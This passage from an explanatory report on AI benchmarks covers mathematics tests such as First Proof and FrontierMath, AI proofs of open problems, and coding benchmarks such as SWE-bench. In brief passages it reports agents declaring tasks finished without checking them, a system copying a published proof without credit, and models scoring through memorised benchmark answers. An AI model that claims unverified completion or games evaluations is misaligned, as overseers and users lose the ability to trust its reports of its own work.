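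Riemer and Peter also cite a remark by Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, that what matters about humanity is its ability to keep asking and answering new questions, which no fixed test can capture. That is a good objection to the exam's name, but it has little bearing on the scores, because he could hold the same view whether models got 3% or 100%.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

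The dispute over this exam is part of an older one about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. In 2021 the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues argued against treating any benchmark as a measure of general ability. They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They focused on ImageNet, an image dataset, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks. They accepted using either for a specific purpose, but thought that a finite set of tasks, often chosen because the data was easy to get, could not represent vision or language as a whole.

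Raji and her colleagues made a conceptual argument and did not measure how often researchers overclaim. Bean and colleagues supplied some of that evidence in their 2025 review, for which 29 experts read and coded the 445 articles. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than noise. Scale Labs does better with its leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, which gives a margin of about two points either way for the top scores and lets models share a rank when their margins overlap. Models with 46.5%, 46.4% and 46.1% are effectively tied.

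Psychologists have long used two checks on a test's validity, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to language models. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree. If MATH, FrontierMath and the AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, then a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less. The simplest model adds a weight to the classical equation for test scores, to show how strongly each test depends on the ability:

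score = weight × ability + error

If two tests' errors are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of each test's correlation with the ability. Two mathematics tests that each correlate 0.9 with mathematical reasoning should correlate 0.81 with each other. If they correlate at 0.3, at least one is measuring something else. If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a law exam as with another mathematics test, the scores are no evidence that it measures mathematics in particular. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to examine 56 AI benchmarks.

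Defenders of benchmarks reply that scores on very different tests rise together, which would be surprising if every test were badly flawed in its own way. This is a good reply to the view that rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam reflect only quirks of the exam, since the same models also improved on software tasks and new mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relies on this pattern to estimate a single capability level for each model from many benchmarks.

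Correlations between benchmarks only partly answer Raji's argument. Newer models have more computing power, more data and better training than older ones, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across models from 2020 to 2026, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age. A better check is to compare models released at about the same time. If the ones that lead in mathematics also lead in law, the tests probably measure a shared general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left out systems that developers had tuned heavily for one benchmark, because their scores would distort its estimate of general capability. That is reasonable, but it also removes some of the cases in which benchmarks disagree most.

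Defenders also point out that no critic has produced a measure free of these faults. Expert judgement varies between markers, as the professors' exams showed, and trials with real users are slow and test models that are soon out of date. This is a fair reason for researchers to keep using benchmarks, but it does not justify accepting broad claims that a benchmark cannot support.

### The benchmarks that developers choose

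Developers choose which scores to announce. If two equally good models take 20 benchmarks and luck decides each narrow lead, each model will lead on about ten, and each developer can truthfully publish a table of its wins.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses developers' choices to decide which benchmarks most need checking. It collected the benchmark tables from five 2026 release reports, for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and three Chinese models, and kept the benchmarks that at least two reports cited. The reasoning is that developers who independently choose the same benchmark treat it as real evidence of ability. The rule removes tests that only one company finds flattering, but it cannot show that the remaining benchmarks are valid, because companies may also copy each other's tables so that customers can compare models.

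Missing scores are harder to interpret. Vellum's September 2026 comparison of leading models on Humanity's Last Exam had no score for OpenAI's Sol. A company does not have to explain why it leaves out a result, and the reason could be a poor score, a different testing policy or a lack of interest in an ageing exam.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google DeepMind researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that developers put too much emphasis on difficult tests. They collected 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into families of four closely related prompts. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the errors.

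Part of that drop would occur even if the mistakes were random, because a model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time will get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The result still matters to anyone who needs a system to work every time, and it supports Marcus's complaint that one good answer does not show that a system is reliable. But Kelly and colleagues chose their questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so their exam, like Humanity's Last Exam, is not a random sample of what people ask.

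### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam*, published in June 2026, argues that high benchmark scores have not led to comparable economic gains in many professions. It replaces exam questions with long professional tasks in which an AI agent, a model that can use software and take many steps on its own, has to produce a finished result that a tester can check. More than 250 industry experts helped write over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields taken from the US government's classification of occupations. The benchmark excludes physical work, and the team plans to keep adding tasks.

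On ALE's hardest tier, common combinations of model and software produced fully correct results less than 1% of the time on average. According to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*, every leading agent, including Fable 5, scored zero there. Agents did better on a subset that needs only a command line, a text interface for controlling a computer. The best agent passed 25.2% of those tasks, compared with 82.0% on Terminal-Bench, an established test of command-line work. BestHub also reports that these tasks take hours to weeks, and that agents often declared a task finished without checking it. Fable 5 cost an average of $15.70 per task, and GPT-5.5 did about as well for $3.80.

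These scores date from the middle of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The scores may also understate how much of the work agents do correctly, because an agent gets credit only for completing the whole task. If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it will finish the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish about 36% of the time. A modest gain in reliability could therefore raise scores suddenly, and anyone who reads the zero as a sign that agents are far from doing such work could be surprised, as the forecasters were by MATH in 2022.

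Agents' Last Exam addresses one of the critics' objections, since passing a task means doing something close to what a professional does, but other objections remain. Its tasks must have verifiable results, which excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement. The tasks are also already well defined, whereas a professional first has to find out what the client wants. The hardest tier also has the opposite problem to saturation, because if every agent scores zero, the benchmark cannot rank them and a developer cannot tell whether a new version has improved.

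## Mathematicians, from contest problems to open problems

Mathematicians nearly always agree in the end on whether a proof is correct, whereas people who grade essays or medical advice often disagree about what a good answer is. Mathematicians have therefore argued less about whether a model succeeded than about what its success means. Between 2024 and 2026, the evidence moved from contests for school students to problems that nobody had solved.

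### Olympiad medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems a year, worth seven points each, for top school students from around the world. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of that year's problems and scored 28, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems worked on some of them for up to three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six. A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six, enough for gold.

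In Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, a mathematics professor gives several reasons for discounting these medals. Companies often let a model write many solutions and submit the best, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the strongest paper. The Olympiad's president said that his organisation could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. In a parallel test of publicly available models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none produced a completely correct solution.

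Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London objected to the contest itself as evidence. He said that he had a gold medal when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate, but was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. His experience is a good reason not to treat an Olympiad score as a measure of research ability. But Buzzard went on to become a research mathematician, so his medal was some evidence of what he could learn to do, and a developer's next model may also improve on the last.

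Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a similar point in 2025, in a passage that Willison quotes. He called an AI that wins gold "obviously immensely impressive" but said this obviously did not mean that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, was clearly near. Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, and added that some of them might soon be overcome. An Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Litt was still right that the medal was weak evidence for such a proof, because weak evidence can point to a true conclusion.

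### FrontierMath

Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024 to test models on mathematics well beyond school contests. More than 60 mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems for it, from hard undergraduate exercises to questions that would take a specialist days. Each has one answer, such as a large number, which a program can check and a model has almost no chance of guessing. The problems were unpublished, and the best models at first solved less than 2%. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, looked at some of the harder problems and expected that AI would not solve them for at least several years.

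Six weeks later, around when OpenAI announced o3's score of 24%, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and its promise not to train on them was only verbal. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organisation should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI earlier.

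A model that had memorised the answers would probably have scored far more than a quarter, so this kind of contamination is unlikely. But a developer can also use a benchmark to decide what kind of mathematics to train on, even if it has promised not to train on the problems themselves. Epoch AI held back some problems to check for such effects. The best score passed 40% by the end of 2025, so models could solve a large part of the benchmark after about one year, not the "several years" Tao had predicted, although the problems he saw were harder than most.

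Epoch AI has since added FrontierMath: Open Problems, which, as Epoch AI describes it, tests models on meaningful research problems that nobody has solved.

### Litt's bet and the first round of First Proof

Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* describes Litt as generally seen as a sceptic who pushes back at hype. In March 2025 he made a bet with Besiroglu, who soon afterwards co-founded Mechanize. Besiroglu (2025) gives the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*. By March 2030, the best models would have to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, without detailed guidance and without spending more than $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt would be the judge.

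Litt bet against this at odds of 3:1, which makes sense only if he put Besiroglu's chance of winning below 25%. One of his reasons was that benchmark scores gave an incomplete picture of what models could do. According to Alberto, Litt still put the models at about the level of contest problems in January 2026.

A test closer to the subject of the bet appeared the next month. A group of mathematicians solved ten questions that had come up in their own research and posted the answers encrypted, so that anyone could try the questions for a week before the solutions were released. They wrote in *First Proof* (2026) that contest questions are an artificial domain, and that nobody yet knew how well AI could answer research questions without an expert's help. Their questions tested only the last stage of research, after someone has found the right question and the framework for it, and each had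 a proof of at most five pages.

The best public models solved two of the ten problems in the organisers' own tests, and Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that outside groups solved only one more. Google and OpenAI, using their own systems, solved as many as eight, at least in part. The companies may have had stronger unreleased models, but they also had more freedom in how they used them. OpenAI says that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of a few attempts on some problems. It says the process was "not as clean as we would like". The gap between three and eight therefore can't show how much better the companies' models were.

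The results prompted Litt to write an essay that mathematicians shared widely. "I now expect to lose this bet", he wrote. He had been gradually shortening his timelines for a year, but had also come to think he was "not correctly calibrated as to the capabilities of existing models", let alone those soon to come. He thought this miscalibration showed more in the mood of his earlier comments than in their content, which he considered largely cautious.

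Litt thought the models were not yet as original as the best mathematicians, and he asked whether a model could invent a new technique or an interesting definition, or ask the right question. But he doubted that any part of research was closed to models in principle, and he asked whether he could pass the hardest of these tests himself. Around the same time, he said he did not expect to be useless in five years and expected to do the best work of his life with the new tools.

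Moving from below 25% to above 50% means moving from odds below 1:3 to odds above 1:1. A combined likelihood ratio slightly more than three can be enough for that, and a year of unexpectedly good results could easily provide evidence that strong. Litt's revision was unusual mainly because he had put a number and a date on his earlier belief, so anyone could see the change.

### Stricter rounds

The first round had no formal grading, and nobody could tell how much people had helped the machines. The organisers then set up a non-profit foundation and ran the second round as a controlled test, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The foundation ran every system on servers it rented. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without further contact. The organisers accepted only public models, or open software built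 around public models. According to Harvard FAS, they turned down offers to test companies' strongest internal systems. Those systems might have scored higher, but mathematicians could not have used them.

Four systems took part, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. A harness is software that calls one or more models repeatedly, for example to have one model check another's proof. About 30 experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two experts read each solution. They sorted the solutions into four categories, from essentially flawless to rejected, and the top two counted as a pass. A solution with a gap could pass only if the referee was sure that a competent mathematician could repair it without anyone needing to check the repair.

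Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil, a harness from Zurich and Aarhus, did best. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that it passed six, and *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports six or seven, because some answers were borderline. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own passed four or five. ProofCouncil cost about $3,200 to run and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro $117.

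The contributors wrote down beforehand how hard they thought their problems were. Richard Schwartz of Brown University set a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had taken about four years to prove. He wrote that a model would have to find its own proof, or recognise that his published paper was relevant and translate its argument to a different kind of map. He would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. One followed it line by line in places and reused his labels without citing him, which the organisers say would count as plagiarism in a human submission. But on a problem about random processes, one system found a correct proof by a new approach that impressed the referees.

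The systems did best when the literature contained something similar. The main idea of the answer was then in print, though the answer was not, which is a mild form of the leak that worries people about exams. Mathematicians also adapt earlier proofs, so the successes still count, but a problem's distance from published work matters as much as its difficulty. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, thought the three unsolved problems tended to be further from anything already published.

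Contributors also screened the problems by trying them on the leading models of April 2026, with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of the final ten. The organisers dropped only two candidates at this stage, one because a model reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper that made it easy. The screening was therefore far milder than the one used for Humanity's Last Exam, though it probably still lowered the scores a little.

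The third round, in October 2026, allowed longer proofs and gave wrong ones negative marks. Leaving a problem blank was not penalized, so a system that could not solve a problem would now score higher by leaving it blank than by submitting a wrong proof.

| | Round one, February 2026 | Round two, June 2026 | Round three, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
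| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | About 30 experts, blind | 30 experts, blind, with negative marks |
| OpenAI's public model alone | Not graded | 4 or 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Best system | Not graded | 6 or 7 (ProofCouncil) | 9 (ProofCouncil) |
| Problems that some system solved | Up to 8, at least partly | 7 | 10 |

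*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other third-round scores. The harness MerLean scored four. Anthropic's entry, Siege, scored three and submitted nothing on five problems. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored zero. First Proof (2026) reports that the cost of running GPT-6 Astra fell to $36. The model's citations remained poor, and only four of its ten solutions adequately credited earlier work.

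The rise from round two to round three is an imperfect measure of progress because both the problems and the scoring changed, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds for this reason. But the longer proofs and the penalties should have made the third round harder, so the models' improvement is probably real.

### Problems without an answer key

The answer to an unpublished problem has to be kept secret, but an open problem has no answer yet, so no model can have seen one in training. A verified solution to an open problem is therefore much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than a high score on an old exam.

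The argument fails if the problem was not really open. In October 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published solutions to problems that Bloom had listed as open because he knew of no solution. Weil deleted his post.

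In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled a problem that was undoubtedly open. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a flat surface. Points arranged in a grid give a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more pairs than it allows. Noga Alon of Princeton called the problem "arguably the best known" in its field, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes it as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

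Larger results followed within months. In July a mathematician at Anthropic reported that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, and in August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Bloom, who had dismissed the claims of the previous October, applied the same standard to the August results, but this time the solutions were new. He called them "big news" and rated them above the unit distance result.

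On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. Its model took 88 hours to produce the solution. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each. That year the mathematician Alain Connes said these problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

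This result raises the possibility of another kind of leak. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic who was working on the same problem with an Anthropic researcher suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies it. Outsiders can't easily test the claim, because only OpenAI can inspect the data its model was given.

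### The October release and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. Within days it had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal in frontier mathematics. They also found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) counts 127 problems with such proofs, about a third of the total.

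The most striking paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. Its nontrivial zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part runs from 0 to 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver at each edge, which became thinner higher up the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This means that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the limits are about 10^14 and 10^8.

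The full proof came six weeks later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean that he had written with Claude. Two independent groups checked the proof and, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports, declared their "full confidence" in it the next day.

Many people had recently expected otherwise. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude attempted the hypothesis in August and failed, although it made progress on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than before. That was a fair judgement on the new result, which did not lead directly to a proof, but the failed attempt turned out to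 be almost useless for predicting how soon a proof would arrive. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

The two results bear differently on Litt's bet, which requires a model to work on its own. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so that result probably cost much more than the others, but the release contained other important work in number theory. Besiroglu already has a strong case, more than three years before the bet's deadline, if Litt judges the mathematics and not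 the writing.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A list of correct multiple-choice answers means little unless the reader knows how many questions the model tried. But even repeated guessing is unlikely to produce a valid 60-page proof, so one verified proof shows that the system can produce such an argument, even if it failed many times before.

The number of attempts matters for predicting the next result. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on roughly 9% of them and, by OpenAI's count, fully solved about 6%. Someone who saw only the solved problems might expect the model to solve most of what it tries. OpenAI published no data on the problems the model failed on, which could have shown where it is weak. Willison (2026) noted that in August OpenAI had not said how many problems its model tried besides the ten it solved. One of OpenAI's researchers,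 Noam Brown, did say, though, that the model had tried other major problems without success.

Counting failures also raises the computing used per result. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of a public model's reasoning for each solution. If it spent as long on each failure, the 4,000 attempts took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per problem with a result. That is still very little computing, whereas OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize problems.

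Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, avoided the selection problem by drawing conjectures at random. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers and took one from each of 200 papers. They gave these to three OpenAI models in turn, with a simple prompt and no mathematical hints. Each later model received only the conjectures still unresolved, along with the earlier attempts.

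| Model | Conjectures tried | Proofs | Counterexamples | Median cost per conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | $1.71 |

The models offered an answer to 125 of the 200 conjectures. A fresh copy of the same model checked each answer and accepted 84% of them, which is about half of all the conjectures. No expert verified the answers, so the share that is correct could be lower.

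The share is much higher than OpenAI's 9%, but OpenAI chose well-known problems that specialists had failed to solve, while many of the sampled conjectures may have had little attention from anyone except the people who posed them. About 60% of the checked counterexamples from the first two passes were standard examples that a specialist would try first. Some worked only because the conjecture was carelessly worded. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element, and another used a graph with a single point. The people who posed those conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases. Open problems avoid contamination, but a model can still solve one as written without answering the question its author meant to ask.

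Jenne and colleagues found that the third pass, which used a stronger model and the earlier attempts, gave more interesting answers. Its counterexamples typically needed a non-obvious construction or a longer argument. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of what models can do with a conjecture, just as one bad answer from GPT-3 was weak evidence about its common sense.

### What mathematicians said as the results came in

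Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at the Collège de France, tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in May 2026 on open problems from a paper about the sizes of sets of sums. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* reports that after 17 minutes the model replaced the paper's construction, whose size grew exponentially, with the best possible one, which grows only quadratically. Gowers then asked it to improve a related result by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT. Its first improvement was a routine modification, but its second, which took less than another hour, used an idea that was "completely original" as far as Rajagopal could tell.

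Gowers wrote that his mathematical contribution to the result was zero. He compared it to "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" and called it a non-trivial extension of Rajagopal's work, though not an amazing one. After a few more model releases, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he described having "the rug pulled" by GPT-5.6 Pro.

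Jacob Tsimerman went further. In July 2026 he won a Fields Medal and announced at the press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Asked about the common view that models will not be good at building theories, he answered that people had first said a machine that could speak would never do mathematics, and then that one that could do contest problems would never do research. He has an interest in the question because of his new employer, but the pattern he describes is real, and Buzzard and Litt made milder versions of the second claim in 2025.

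Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same event, expected AI to help mathematicians, not replace them. People would supply new theories and AI would fill in technical details. "The AI will get stronger, but then we'll redefine what are technical details", he said. Mathematicians have adapted to computers this way so far, but hardly any result could refute his prediction, because whatever a model learns to do would then count as a technical detail.

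Tao expected that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve many of them, including "quite high-profile ones" (Live Science, *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*). The October release was close to what he described. In April he said that 2025 was the year AI became useful for many different tasks (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

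Understanding AI reports that Tao had "recently speculated" that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The article paraphrases him and doesn't say how confident he was, so this may have been a passing guess rather than a forecast. A March interview quotes him directly, but on the problem's difficulty rather than on when it might be solved. He said mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure that a proof needs "a new type of mathematics" or a connection between two previously unlinked areas. If the 2050 guess is right, Tao foresaw how many problems AI would solve but not how soon it would reach the hardest ones.

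The number theorists sounded more shaken. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote of the quasi-Riemann result, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that he had never thought he would see it proved in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Their estimates had been very low, but neither had registered a probability, so it is impossible to say how far those estimates moved.

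### Proof and understanding

For most of history, mathematicians could accept a new proof only by following its reasoning. Lean lets a computer check a proof, so they can now accept one without understanding it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge was not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude had worked out, and that he warned his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

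A computer's check also applies only to the code. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement in the file, but a person has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. The accompanying paper may also differ from the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match its paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its model may have produced two different proofs. Anyone who wants to learn from the result has to work out which proof they are reading.

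After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter arguing that companies that use open problems to show off new models may close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. The complaint makes sense because a famous open problem leads mathematicians to invent methods that are also useful elsewhere. Tao told an audience at Caltech in October that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that blindly optimising for it is "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

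The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng comparing the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great achievement for helicopters but not for mountaineering. The comparison suits mathematics as an activity people value for its own sake. It works less well for mathematics as knowledge, because hundreds of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold without that assumption whether or not anyone understands the proof.

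A lack of human understanding also doesn't show that the model found nothing new. Leech and colleagues note that the quasi-Riemann paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Keating also found many familiar ideas in it, which people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. Mathematicians have often won prizes for smaller contributions. They are still studying the full proof and may need months to say whether it contains the new kind of mathematics that Tao expected.

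The strongest remaining doubt is whether models can do the work that comes before a proof, such as finding a good conjecture or the right definition. Jenne and colleagues found that the models' answers introduced very few new definitions, though they treat new definitions as only one possible sign of novelty. Abouzaid and colleagues consider the work before a proof at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure it. Mathematicians who disagree about whether models can build theories therefore have no agreed test to settle the question.

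## Software benchmarks and METR's time horizon

Programmers have long used automated tests to check whether code behaves as it should, much as mathematicians now use proof checkers. But a test checks only what its author thought of, and developers also care whether other people can read and maintain the code. Researchers who measure AI on programming have therefore changed their views of the tests as well as the models.

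### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have already resolved. A model receives the report or request, along with the code from before the developers' change, and has to write its own change. It never sees the tests used to grade its code. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct change, and others check that nothing else has broken. The model solves a problem only if its code passes every test.

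Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. It released this set in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The best score on it rose from about 55% at the end of 2024 to 80.9% a year later, somewhat below the 88% that AI Digest's respondents had expected. At one point Epoch AI was confident that only 5–10% of the problems were flawed.

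In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Many tests checked for details that the problem description never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three because the developers had fixed all three at once.

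About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty, well above Epoch AI's estimate. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to that limit.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, from memory.

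OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. The evidence supports this well for the last few points of improvement, but less well for the earlier rise from 55% to 75%. That rise is larger than the share of tasks that were faulty, though leaked answers may have helped with sound tasks too. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the test, since Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history.

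OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score only 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered a detail missing from the task.

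### What maintainers would accept

A change to an open-source project must do more than pass the tests. The project's maintainers review each proposed change (a "pull request") and decide whether to merge it into the main code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

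The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automated tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem.

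The maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated ones. METR also found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly over time, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR counted only record-setting models. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thought that better prompts might solve many of the problems, and it did not conclude that models were unable to write acceptable code.

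Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether maintainers would merge a model's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, each spending over 40 hours per task. A solution scores zero if it has any of the task's "blockers", which are faults that would stop a merge. Other solutions earn points for qualities such as readability. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

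One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is the same, but if someone later changes the function, only the first line of these warnings will change. The maintainer treated this as a blocker, although the code would have passed an automated test of the program's output.

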